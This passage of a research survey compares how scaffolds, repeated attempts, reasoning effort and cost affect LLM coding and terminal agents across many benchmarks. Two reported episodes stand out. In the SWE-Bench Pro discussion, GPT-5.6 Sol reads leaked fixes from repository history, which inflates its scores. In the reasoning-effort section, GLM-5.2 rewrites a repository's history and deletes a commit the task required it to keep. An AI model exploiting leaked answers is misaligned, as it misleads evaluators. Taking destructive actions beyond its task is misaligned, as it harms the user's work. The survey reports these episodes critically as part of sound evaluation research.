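Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and registered that prediction before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five closed models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it starts.

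The measure was the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. On the easier questions, this difference shrank as Anthropic's three models got stronger, as predicted, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace therefore rejected the prediction.

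These figures leave out attempts that failed because Anthropic's interface returned an error code the software couldn't read. Most of these errors occurred with Opus and Sonnet in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting the attempts as failures understates how well those scaffolds perform, but leaving them out may overstate it, because the error arose when fetching web pages and may have been more common on questions that needed many of them. If the attempts are counted as failures, the differences on the harder questions are 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Opus (down from 28), 10 for Sonnet and 6 for GPT-5.5. Haiku, the weakest model, is then the most sensitive to the scaffold, but the others follow no clear order of strength.

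ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor, so its results reflect differences in tools as well as structure. Starace turned reasoning off for every model, though people usually leave it on for hard questions. None of the five models is open-weight.

A weak model can also be sensitive to scaffolds because one of them lowers its score, which doesn't help it compete with a stronger model. On the easier questions, for example, Haiku scored 22.6% in the scaffold that plans first, about 23 points below its best score.

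The two studies are compatible if a weak model benefits most when it first receives tools and has no consistent advantage once it has them. Every scaffold in Starace's study had tools, while the baseline in Pham and colleagues' study had none. The transfer experiments also suggest that a model's starting score is a poor predictor of its gain from a better scaffold. In Huang and colleagues' table, GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both start at 50.0%, yet one gains 23.3 points and the other 3.8. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in Lin and colleagues' test, gained less than the other two models that received the scaffold.

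Whether scaffold gains carry over also depends on how they are measured. The same scaffold raised the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3.5 by 8.4 points each, but it removed 30% of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures and only 15% of Qwen3.5's.

### Models that depend on one scaffold

Some strong models are far more sensitive than weaker ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyWorkBench*, tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks that mix several languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Each score is the average share of the requirements met:

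| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 92.3 | 77.8 | 80.5 | 69.8 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 79.7 | 70.9 | 80.0 | 61.2 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.5 | 79.4 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 79.3 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 79.6 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 79.7 | 8.9 |
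| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 85.5 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 80.1 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 78.5 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 0.9 |

The two Claude models' scores vary most across scaffolds, and both models do worst in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1's scores hardly vary. Which model looks better therefore depends on which scaffold both use. Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 6.8 points in Claude Code but trails it by 18.9 in Codex. When each model uses its own best scaffold, Opus leads by 3.6 points.

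Li and colleagues label these scores pass@1, but each is the best of up to three complete runs. The scores are therefore somewhat too high, and differences of a few points mean little. Chance is less likely to explain the spreads of around 20 points.

Training is one likely source of such dependence. Researchers can test this with open-weight models by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (further training). *DCAS* (2026) reports such a test with four open-weight models of 30 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for agentic coding. Two were trained on trajectories recorded in OpenHands, the scaffold used for most public trajectory collections, and two were trained by other methods. All four models and their base models were run in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

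Every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold it had not trained on, by as much as the 29 points Liu and Han cite. The base models varied less between scaffolds than any of the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that fine-tuning created the dependence on the scaffold. Part of this difference may arise because a base model that scores low everywhere has less room to vary. Training on a wider variety of trajectories did not remove the dependence in Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, the one model of the four described as having learned from several formats.

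Some of the failures were purely technical. Two models had been fine-tuned for a context length that conflicted with a fixed limit in Claude Code, so their requests failed completely until the researchers found a workaround. Both ran normally in OpenHands.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model to catch up with closed ones can improve it in one scaffold but leave it less able to use a better scaffold that appears later.

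### Which parts carry over

Lin and colleagues tested the parts of their scaffold separately, by adding each one alone to the starting scaffold and running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench:

| Part added | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: 12 lessons from earlier tasks | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools: a shell that also shows relevant hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware: a forced check before the agent finishes | 71.9% | +2.2 |
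| System prompt: 79 lines of working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think this is because the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to check its work, so it wastes steps on repeated checks. On the hardest 30 tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with memory alone, ten points more than with the complete scaffold. A user who moves a scaffold to another model may therefore do better with some of its parts than with all of them.

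From this table, Lin and colleagues conclude that the factual structure of a scaffold transfers across tasks and models, while written strategy doesn't. The experiment can't establish that, because it used only the original model and tasks. The middleware and the prompt also each changed the result by only about two of the 89 tasks, a difference that a rerun could produce by chance. Memory, which helped most, consists of written advice, so the useful distinction may be between specific lessons and general rules.

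There is a little evidence on how tuned prompts perform on new tasks. Lin and colleagues compared their scaffold with two methods that change only the text the model receives, not its tools. After tuning on Terminal-Bench, the two methods scored 74.6% and 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 75.2% for the untuned scaffold, and used 29% and 11% more tokens. The differences in success are only three and five tasks out of 500, so the extra token use is the clearer drawback.

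Complete scaffolds that combine tools, stored lessons and checks produced gains in all eleven transfers to a different model in the three studies. None of these studies transferred the parts one at a time, so any part could have produced the gains. Whether a part helps also depends on how the new model is run, as Lewis found when trimming old tool output in narrow and wide context windows.

The failures to carry over are easiest to see in formats and fixed limits. For example, gpt-oss-120b kept calling a missing editing tool, and the context limit stopped the two fine-tuned models in Claude Code.

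## Repeated attempts and choosing among them

Running a model several times on the same task takes no tuning and works with any model. The 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys* made the best-known case for it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 smaller software repairs, the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two closed models, solved 43%. In the same scaffold, DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the tasks in five attempts for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger closed model, solved 26.7% and cost $51.

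The closed models had only one attempt each, though, and these percentages measure coverage. The benchmark's hidden tests identified the successful attempts, and someone with a new bug has no such tests. When the researchers had to choose an answer without the answer key, extra attempts soon stopped helping. On a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of the open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over that range, accuracy stayed near 41% and improved by no more than a percentage point, whether the final answer was chosen by majority voting or by a reward model (a model trained to score answers).

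### Two small models and a large one

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured coverage and selection separately on terminal tasks. It compared two models with 9 billion parameters, which run on a consumer device, to GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion and needs a data centre. Of the two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B is a general model and Tmax-9B is the same model after further training for terminal work. All three models are open-weight, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about closed models.

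Each model made 32 attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and in TBLite, an easier set of 100 terminal tasks. Every attempt started in a fresh copy of the environment. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B succeeded in 31.5% of its attempts and solved 61.8% of the tasks at least once, close to GLM-5.2's single-attempt score of 62.3%. On TBLite, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with GLM-5.2's single-attempt score of 72.8%. But GLM-5.2 also improves with 32 attempts, to 92.0%. Its lead over Tmax-9B on TBLite is 17.7 points when each model gets one attempt and 8.0 points when each gets 32.

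Some small models benefit less. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), the older open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved hardly any more tasks on Terminal-Bench 1.0 with more attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on terminal trajectories solved more tasks than the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B at nearly every number of attempts.

To measure how well models choose among attempts, Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the task and the log of an attempt, which included the commands and their output but not the agent's private reasoning. The model wrote a short analysis and a score between 0 and 1, and the attempt with the highest score became the answer. The table shows the success rates when the 32 attempts came from Qwen3.5-9B. The last row shows the success rate of GLM-5.2 when it did the tasks itself.

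| Who chooses among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| A perfect selector | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2's own single attempt | 72.8% | 62.3% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B closes about a third of the gap to GLM-5.2's single-attempt score by choosing among its own attempts. GLM-5.2 chooses better from the same attempts, but anyone able to run GLM-5.2 would get a higher score by giving it the task directly. GLM-5.2 would also read far less that way, because choosing among 32 attempts can mean reading 32 logs of up to 128,000 tokens each, or about 4 million tokens per task.

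The mlflow-register task shows how a small model's judgement fails. Qwen3.5-9B solved the task once in 32 attempts, but as a judge it scored 31 of them as successes, so its choice was right only 3% of the time. GLM-5.2 picked out the one success from the same logs.

This weakness matters even more when both models choose among their own attempts. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 recovered 74% of the gap between its average attempt and its coverage, while Tmax-9B recovered 23%. That puts GLM-5.2 at about 87% and Tmax-9B at about 62%. GLM-5.2's lead therefore grows from 18 points on the average attempt to 25, even though the models' coverage differs by only 8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the shares recovered are closer, at 52% and 44%, so the lead there could grow or shrink.

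The small models also can't predict which tasks are worth the extra attempts. Before starting, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by an average of 41 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 24 and GLM-5.2 by 15. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on the token-auth-websocket task and failed all 32 attempts. A system that passes a task to a larger model only when the small one predicts failure would have left this task with Qwen3.5-9B.

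However, these judges could only read text and could not run anything in the finished environment. Suvarna and colleagues suggest testing judges that can. A small model might choose much better if it could check whether a server responds instead of inferring it from a log.

### Choosing among software patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues, whose theory explains how repeated comparisons can amplify a weak signal, selected patches much more successfully on SWE-bench Verified. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, eight times on each task and chose among the patches with a critic and a comparator, as in their theory, but made the critic more lenient. It judged each patch five times, and the procedure dropped only patches that received no positive votes. A patch won a pairing only if the comparator preferred it in both orders of presentation.

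A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, the patch selected from eight attempts solved 76.4%, and a perfect selector would have solved 79.0%. The selector therefore recovered 78% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, or about 75% if the baseline is the eight attempts' average of 68.4%. No selector could have solved most of the remaining tasks, because 89% of them had no correct patch among the eight. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the number of tasks with at least one correct patch by only one.

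They also ran three open-weight models, using a simpler procedure with three comparisons per pair and no critic:

| Model | Average attempt | Selected patch | Coverage in 8 attempts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

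The four models' average single-attempt scores differ by up to 14.6 points, but their coverage differs by at most 4.4 points. The benchmark probably accounts for part of this convergence. OpenAI's audit implies that about 16% of the benchmark's tasks are nearly impossible to pass legitimately, which would limit coverage to about 84%, and all four models are approaching that limit.

The differences largely return after selection. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's deficit to GPT-5.4 nano falls from 14.6 points to 8.6, while Gemma-4-31B's grows from 12.4 to 14.7. For Gemma, the comparator did slightly worse than taking the first attempt, which solved 61.8%. Picking the patch whose text most resembled the others solved 62.6% and needed no judge.

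A selector can also lack information. In the main experiment, the comparator saw the issue and the two patches, but not the code they changed. When Qwen3.6-27B judged its own eight patches, access to the repository raised the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6%, or 13 more tasks. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that the model recovered 24% of the gap without the repository and 40% with it. Those shares imply an average success rate of 63.2% per attempt, but the paper elsewhere gives 66.4% for this model, which would make the shares about 5% and 25%. The 2.6-point improvement from repository access is the same with either baseline. Still, the simpler procedure in the table reached 72.3% on this model's patches, so how a judge compares patches may matter as much as what it can read.

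### Where the signal comes from

The most dependable way to choose among attempts is to use tests that come with the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, ran five open-weight models on 100 programming-contest problems. Such problems include a few public examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Each model wrote three programs per problem, and 457 of the resulting 500 sets contained at least one correct program.

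A single attempt per problem gave 419 correct submissions. Generating three programs and choosing the one that passed the most public examples raised the total to 453. When the model read all three programs and chose one, the total was 376, below the single-attempt result, even though the model could run the same examples.

Most of that loss occurred because the judge often failed to return a usable choice and the system then submitted nothing, not because the judge chose badly. When Yang and colleagues changed the rule to submit the first available program instead, the total rose to 437. The effect was clearest for the open-weight GLM-5, which solved 66 problems in one attempt and wrote at least one correct program for 88. With the original judge, the system submitted a correct program for 55 of those 88. The new rule raised this to 78, and selecting with the public examples raised it to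 87.

These problems are too easy to show much about whether open models can catch up with closed ones. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of them in a single attempt. The closed Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93, or 99 after a library missing from the testing machine was installed. On the study's 60 mathematics problems, which come without examples, DeepSeek improved from 46 to 52 when it chose among three answers, while Opus solved 57 in one attempt.

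Tests in ordinary software are less dependable. *Large Language Monkeys* found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite had test suites that gave different results when rerun on the same patch. With 250 attempts, there are many opportunities for a wrong patch to pass by chance. A patch that leaves the reported bug in place can also pass the repository's existing tests, because nobody has yet written a test for that bug.

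An agent can write that test itself. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes coding agents that learn from trajectories in which code was executed, then spend extra turns writing and running tests during an attempt. This gives the agent feedback, but a model that misreads the issue will probably write a test with the same mistake. In Suvarna and colleagues' analysis of failed attempts, agents often checked their work without checking the properties the task required. Such weak checks were among the most frequent faults of all three models and were more common in the small ones. A self-written test is therefore more convincing if it first fails on the old code in the way the bug report describes.

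If no test exists, a verifier trained on past attempts and their outcomes can also choose among attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) reports the largest gain. Its 32-billion-parameter coding agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, and 68.2% when a trained verifier of the same size chose among eight. Two earlier verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% on the same agent's attempts. They score an attempt by the probability of a yes or no answer, whereas the new one first predicts a detailed test report without running the code. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* obtained smaller gains from 32 attempts with open-source verifiers, at most 7.9 points for its smaller models and 4.5 for its 32-billion-parameter model. In every case, the result remained far below coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solved.

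Without a specially trained verifier, the model can grade its own work, which takes less work to set up but seems to help less. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that when the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super scored three of its own attempts at each task, its results improved by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Three attempts leave less room for improvement than eight or 32, so these figures don't show that the model is a worse judge than the ones above.

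### Repairing the last attempt or starting again

An agent can look at what went wrong in an attempt and try to fix it, instead of making independent attempts. Whether fixing errors works better depends largely on where the agent gets its information about them.

Wang and colleagues compared revising the previous attempt with making independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three closed models and five attempts per task. When the models had no tests, revising raised the average score by 1.1 points, compared with about 4 points for choosing among five independent attempts. When the models learned after each attempt whether it had passed the hidden tests, they solved 87.1% of the tasks within five attempts by revising, compared with 82.0% through independent attempts.

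Feedback from tests helped the weakest model least. Repair beat independent attempts by 3.5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.2 for GPT-5.4. In a single attempt, GPT-5.4 mini trailed GPT-5.4 by 19 points. Giving each model five independent attempts cut the gap to 13 points, while five rounds of repair cut it to about 16. That 3-point difference is fewer than three tasks. However, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, where repair from error messages became more competitive as models got stronger and weaker models gained more from fresh attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh attempts also picked tokens more randomly.

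Starting again may therefore be the safer choice for small open-weight models. This also agrees with *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), in which independent attempts beat sequential ones on programming problems for two open-weight models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and for the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Self-criticism without outside feedback helps a model little and can make its results worse. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B criticise and revise their answers. Across both models, this corrected two mathematics answers but made one correct answer wrong, and the models solved one fewer programming problem. On AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated apps, DeepSeek's successes fell from 78 to 55 out of 160 when it reviewed its progress after every two turns, a drop that is unlikely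 to be due to chance.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes a scaffold in which only outside checks on the result's format, the files and the environment's behaviour can accept the work, even if the model claims it has finished. Even with real feedback, most of the benefit usually comes from the first few rounds. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts the number at one to three, after which results level off or get worse because some of the feedback is misleading.

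A scaffold can also combine the two approaches. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses parts of earlier trajectories instead of starting every attempt from scratch. On SWE-bench Verified, it cost up to 17.4% less than plain repeated attempts and solved more tasks. With the open-weight Devstral Small 2 on SWE-bench Pro and Multilingual, it improved results by up to 22.6% and cut costs by up to 9.0%. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where closed models write programs together with machine-checkable proofs, the best split between longer runs and more attempts changed with the total budget.

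### Tasks with a reliable check and tasks with one attempt

Formal mathematics is the clearest case of coverage turning directly into results. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran the open-weight Goedel-Prover-V2-8B five times on hard problems from the miniF2F collection. A single attempt proved 19.5% of them on average. Having a model choose among the attempts without the proof checker raised this to 25.0%, although the gain might be due to chance. With the proof checker, a user would get the full coverage of 32.3%, the share of problems that at least one attempt proved.

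Planning problems with exact rules are similar. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 59.5% of the tasks with its first plan. When the model wrote five plans per task, a simple checking program found a correct one for 99.0% of the tasks. A committee of model judges did just as well, but the whole procedure used 113.7 million tokens, compared with 18.1 million with the program.

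Most professional work has no check like this. METR's reviewers found that a patch can pass every test and still be one a maintainer would reject, and no program can confirm that a report is sound or that a spreadsheet answers the intended question. For this work, more attempts realistically help only as far as a judge can pick out the better ones.

Other tasks permit only one attempt because the actions have lasting effects. Yang and colleagues treated AppWorld this way, so their agents drafted two or four plans, picked one and carried it out once. On average over the five models, success fell by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 points with four.

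Much of this drop reflects a failure of the scaffold. Missing plans and unusable choices often stopped MiniMax M2.5 and gpt-oss-120b before they did anything, and MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage in 159 of 160 tasks. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are more informative. It solved 48.7% of the tasks directly, 51.2% with two plans and 50.6% with four, and chance could explain these differences. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 92.5% in a single attempt, so choosing between plans did almost nothing to close a gap of more than 40 points.

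Whether a task allows several attempts often depends more on the user's set-up than on the task. Yang and colleagues counted terminal work as irreversible, but Suvarna and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each terminal task by giving every attempt its own copy of the machine. A company that can copy a server can do the same and apply only the chosen result to the real one, but it can't do this with a payment or an email to a customer.

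The same distinction applies to attacks on computer systems. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can test thousands of attempts in private, and a successful break-in is usually easy to recognise. Against a live system that the attacker can't copy, each failed attempt may alert the defenders or crash the target, so a weak model's high coverage is much less useful.

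## Longer reasoning, larger budgets and their cost

A user can have a model use more tokens on each attempt instead of making more attempts. Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write. Developers build this setting into their models in different ways, so "high" means something different for each model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the prompt, while Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget on each problem.

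In the Django repair, a model at higher effort might work out how the dollar sign behaves before it edits the file. With more steps it could open another file or run another test, and a further attempt would start again from the original code. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) points out that extra steps can bring in new information. Longer reasoning within a step can use only what the model already knows or has read. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that the benefits of longer runs levelled off.

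The effort setting also changes the number of steps. Sun and colleagues looked at software repairs that the closed GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level. Between low effort and the highest level they tested, the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input tokens, which include the resent conversation, accounted for $0.43 of the cost increase.

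Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks that the small closed model GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as running it at low effort, and took an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

### Does more reasoning help an agent?

The best-known doubts about higher reasoning effort come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. If effort made no difference, chance would produce that result in at least half of the combinations, so the finding suggests little average benefit rather than harm. All four models were closed, and the tests of the three Anthropic models compared no reasoning with a budget of only 4,096 tokens.

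Sun and colleagues tested newer models, four of them open-weight, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with one run per task. Inkling is an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The top level is "max" for the open-weight models and "xhigh" for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they did not run at "max" because of the price.

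| Model | Terminal-Bench, low | high | top | SWE-Bench Pro, low | high | top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.2 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | no such level | 71.9 | 71.9 | no such level | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 31.5 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 54.5 |

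DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling gained on both benchmarks, though Inkling solved the most Terminal-Bench tasks (42.7%) with reasoning turned off. Kimi K3 solved seven fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench at max than at high, but eight more on SWE-Bench Pro. Each task was run only once, so chance probably explains some of these differences. Four repeated runs on another benchmark supported this, since tasks that a model solved at low effort but failed at a higher level were about as common as chance would predict.

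Raising the reasoning effort of all the models doesn't consistently help the open-weight ones catch up. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 points at low effort and 12 at the top level, while Kimi leads by one point at low effort and trails by nine at the top. The open-weight models also had three to nine times the standard time limit, to allow for the service that hosted them. On SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi and DeepSeek lead at the top level by five and six tasks, but the scoring favours cheap models because it counts a successful repair as a failure if it cost more than $5.

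The SWE-Bench Pro figures in the table come from a corrected version of the benchmark. The original machines contained later repository history, including the fixes, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the top level. Raising its effort from low to the top level appeared to add 16 points in the original version, but added none once the history was removed. Kimi's gain shrank from 27 points to 16, so some real benefit probably remained, but a benchmark that exposes the fixes can make longer reasoning look much more valuable than it is.

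Models spend part of the extra effort checking their work, which doesn't always help. On a Terminal-Bench task about removing secrets from a repository, GLM-5.2 passed at the lower effort level. At max effort it checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit that the task required it to keep.

Tests of other models are equally mixed:

- High effort helped both gpt-oss models, the smaller one in Mavrin's scaffold and the larger one on AppWorld.
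- In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, going from low to high effort improved five of ten models accessed through an API, made no significant difference to four and harmed one.
- On *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train small language models, high effort helped the closed GPT-5.3 Codex but not its predecessor GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

### Where the extra tokens go

Kimi K3 reveals its full reasoning, so researchers can see what the extra text contributes. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran it at four effort levels on software repair, customer service and general tool use. Raising effort from low to high improved its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it further to max used another 0.8 million tokens with no measurable improvement, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change.

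They also deleted some of the reasoning during attempts. At each turn, another model marked passages that repeated earlier information or added nothing, the software removed them, and Kimi chose its action again from what was left. Removing 41% of its reasoning left the success rate on SWE-bench Verified almost unchanged, at 89.5% compared with 89.0%. Removing all of it lowered the rate to 73.0%. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, removing 46% lowered success from 65.0% to 62.3%, and removing everything lowered it to 56.0%. Kimi evidently needs its reasoning but could manage with much less text. The method saves little, because the model still writes the text before the software deletes it.

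A user can also save high effort for the tasks that need it. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if an outside check rejected the result. For Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, this raised success from 73.0% to 84.3% and cost 30.5% less than always using the highest effort. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success also rose, but costs increased by 39% and 88%, respectively.

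The method never scored below a single run at top effort, which is unsurprising because it amounts to that run plus an extra attempt at low effort. It also needs a reliable check. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did no better overall than choosing at random.

### Scaffolds that use more tokens for the same result

The scaffold affects the bill too. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 on 50 terminal tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Their token totals include failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved:

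| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Success rates differ by at most 8 points between scaffolds, which is close to what chance could produce with 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task differ by a factor of about 40. Vats and Golev conclude that the choice of scaffold affects cost far more than success.

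But the factor of 40 is hard to believe. Goose's total averages under 800 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 in OpenCode. An agent that resends its conversation every turn can hardly use so few. Liu and Han found that even mini-SWE-agent, a very light scaffold, needed 800 tokens per call for its instructions and tool definitions alone. Goose's total probably leaves out most of the resent text, which the other two scaffolds count. Vats and Golev mention that differences in token counting may contribute to the ratio, but they treat it as robust. OpenHands and OpenCode, which count tokens in the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

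Larger experiments point to differences of that more modest size. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), with 642 tasks, Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with little difference in success. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. On *LoLBench* (2026), the closed Claude Opus 5 solved 14 tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but cost 2.8 times as much in mini-SWE-agent. Which scaffold is cheaper therefore depends on the model and the work, and choosing well may allow about twice as many attempts on a fixed budget.

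### What a lower price buys

AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12.

The saving matters on harder tasks, where the cheap model often fails and may need many attempts. If every attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. If Opus 4.5 always succeeded, DeepSeek would need to solve the task at least 2.2% of the time to match its cost per success. GLM-5.2 would need a success rate of 40% to match Opus 4.6.

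But failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. If a failed attempt costs twice as much as a successful one, the thresholds rise to 4.4% for DeepSeek and 57% for GLM-5.2.

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 45 independent attempts. A price difference like DeepSeek's can therefore make up for a much weaker model, provided the task has a reliable check and the model has some chance of solving it. GLM-5.2's price allows only two attempts for each one by Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 has to be nearly as good as Opus 4.6.

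Hosting companies charge customers these prices, which are a poor guide to the cost of running a model on one's own machine. The owner of a machine pays for it even when it is idle, while a hosting company can spread that expense over many customers and may set its prices with a large margin or none. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so its real costs may have differed from its estimates.

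List prices also don't reflect the cost of long conversations. Hosting companies usually charge the same per token at any length, but each new token takes more computation as the conversation grows. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured this on rented H100 data-centre chips in *You don't need long context*. Generating a token with a 256,000-token context window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token window for GLM-5.2, and 7 times as much for Qwen3 Coder Next.

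A small model on a rented chip can cost more than a larger one from a hosting company, unless its user runs many tasks at once. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that 400 coding tasks run one after another took about 28 hours on an H100 with Gemma 4 and 19 hours with Qwen 3.6. As a rough comparison, those hours would cost about $108 and $73 at the $3.85 an hour that Belcak and colleagues paid, while the same tasks cost about $25 with GLM and $100 with the closed GPT-5.5 at list prices.

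### The limits of a local machine

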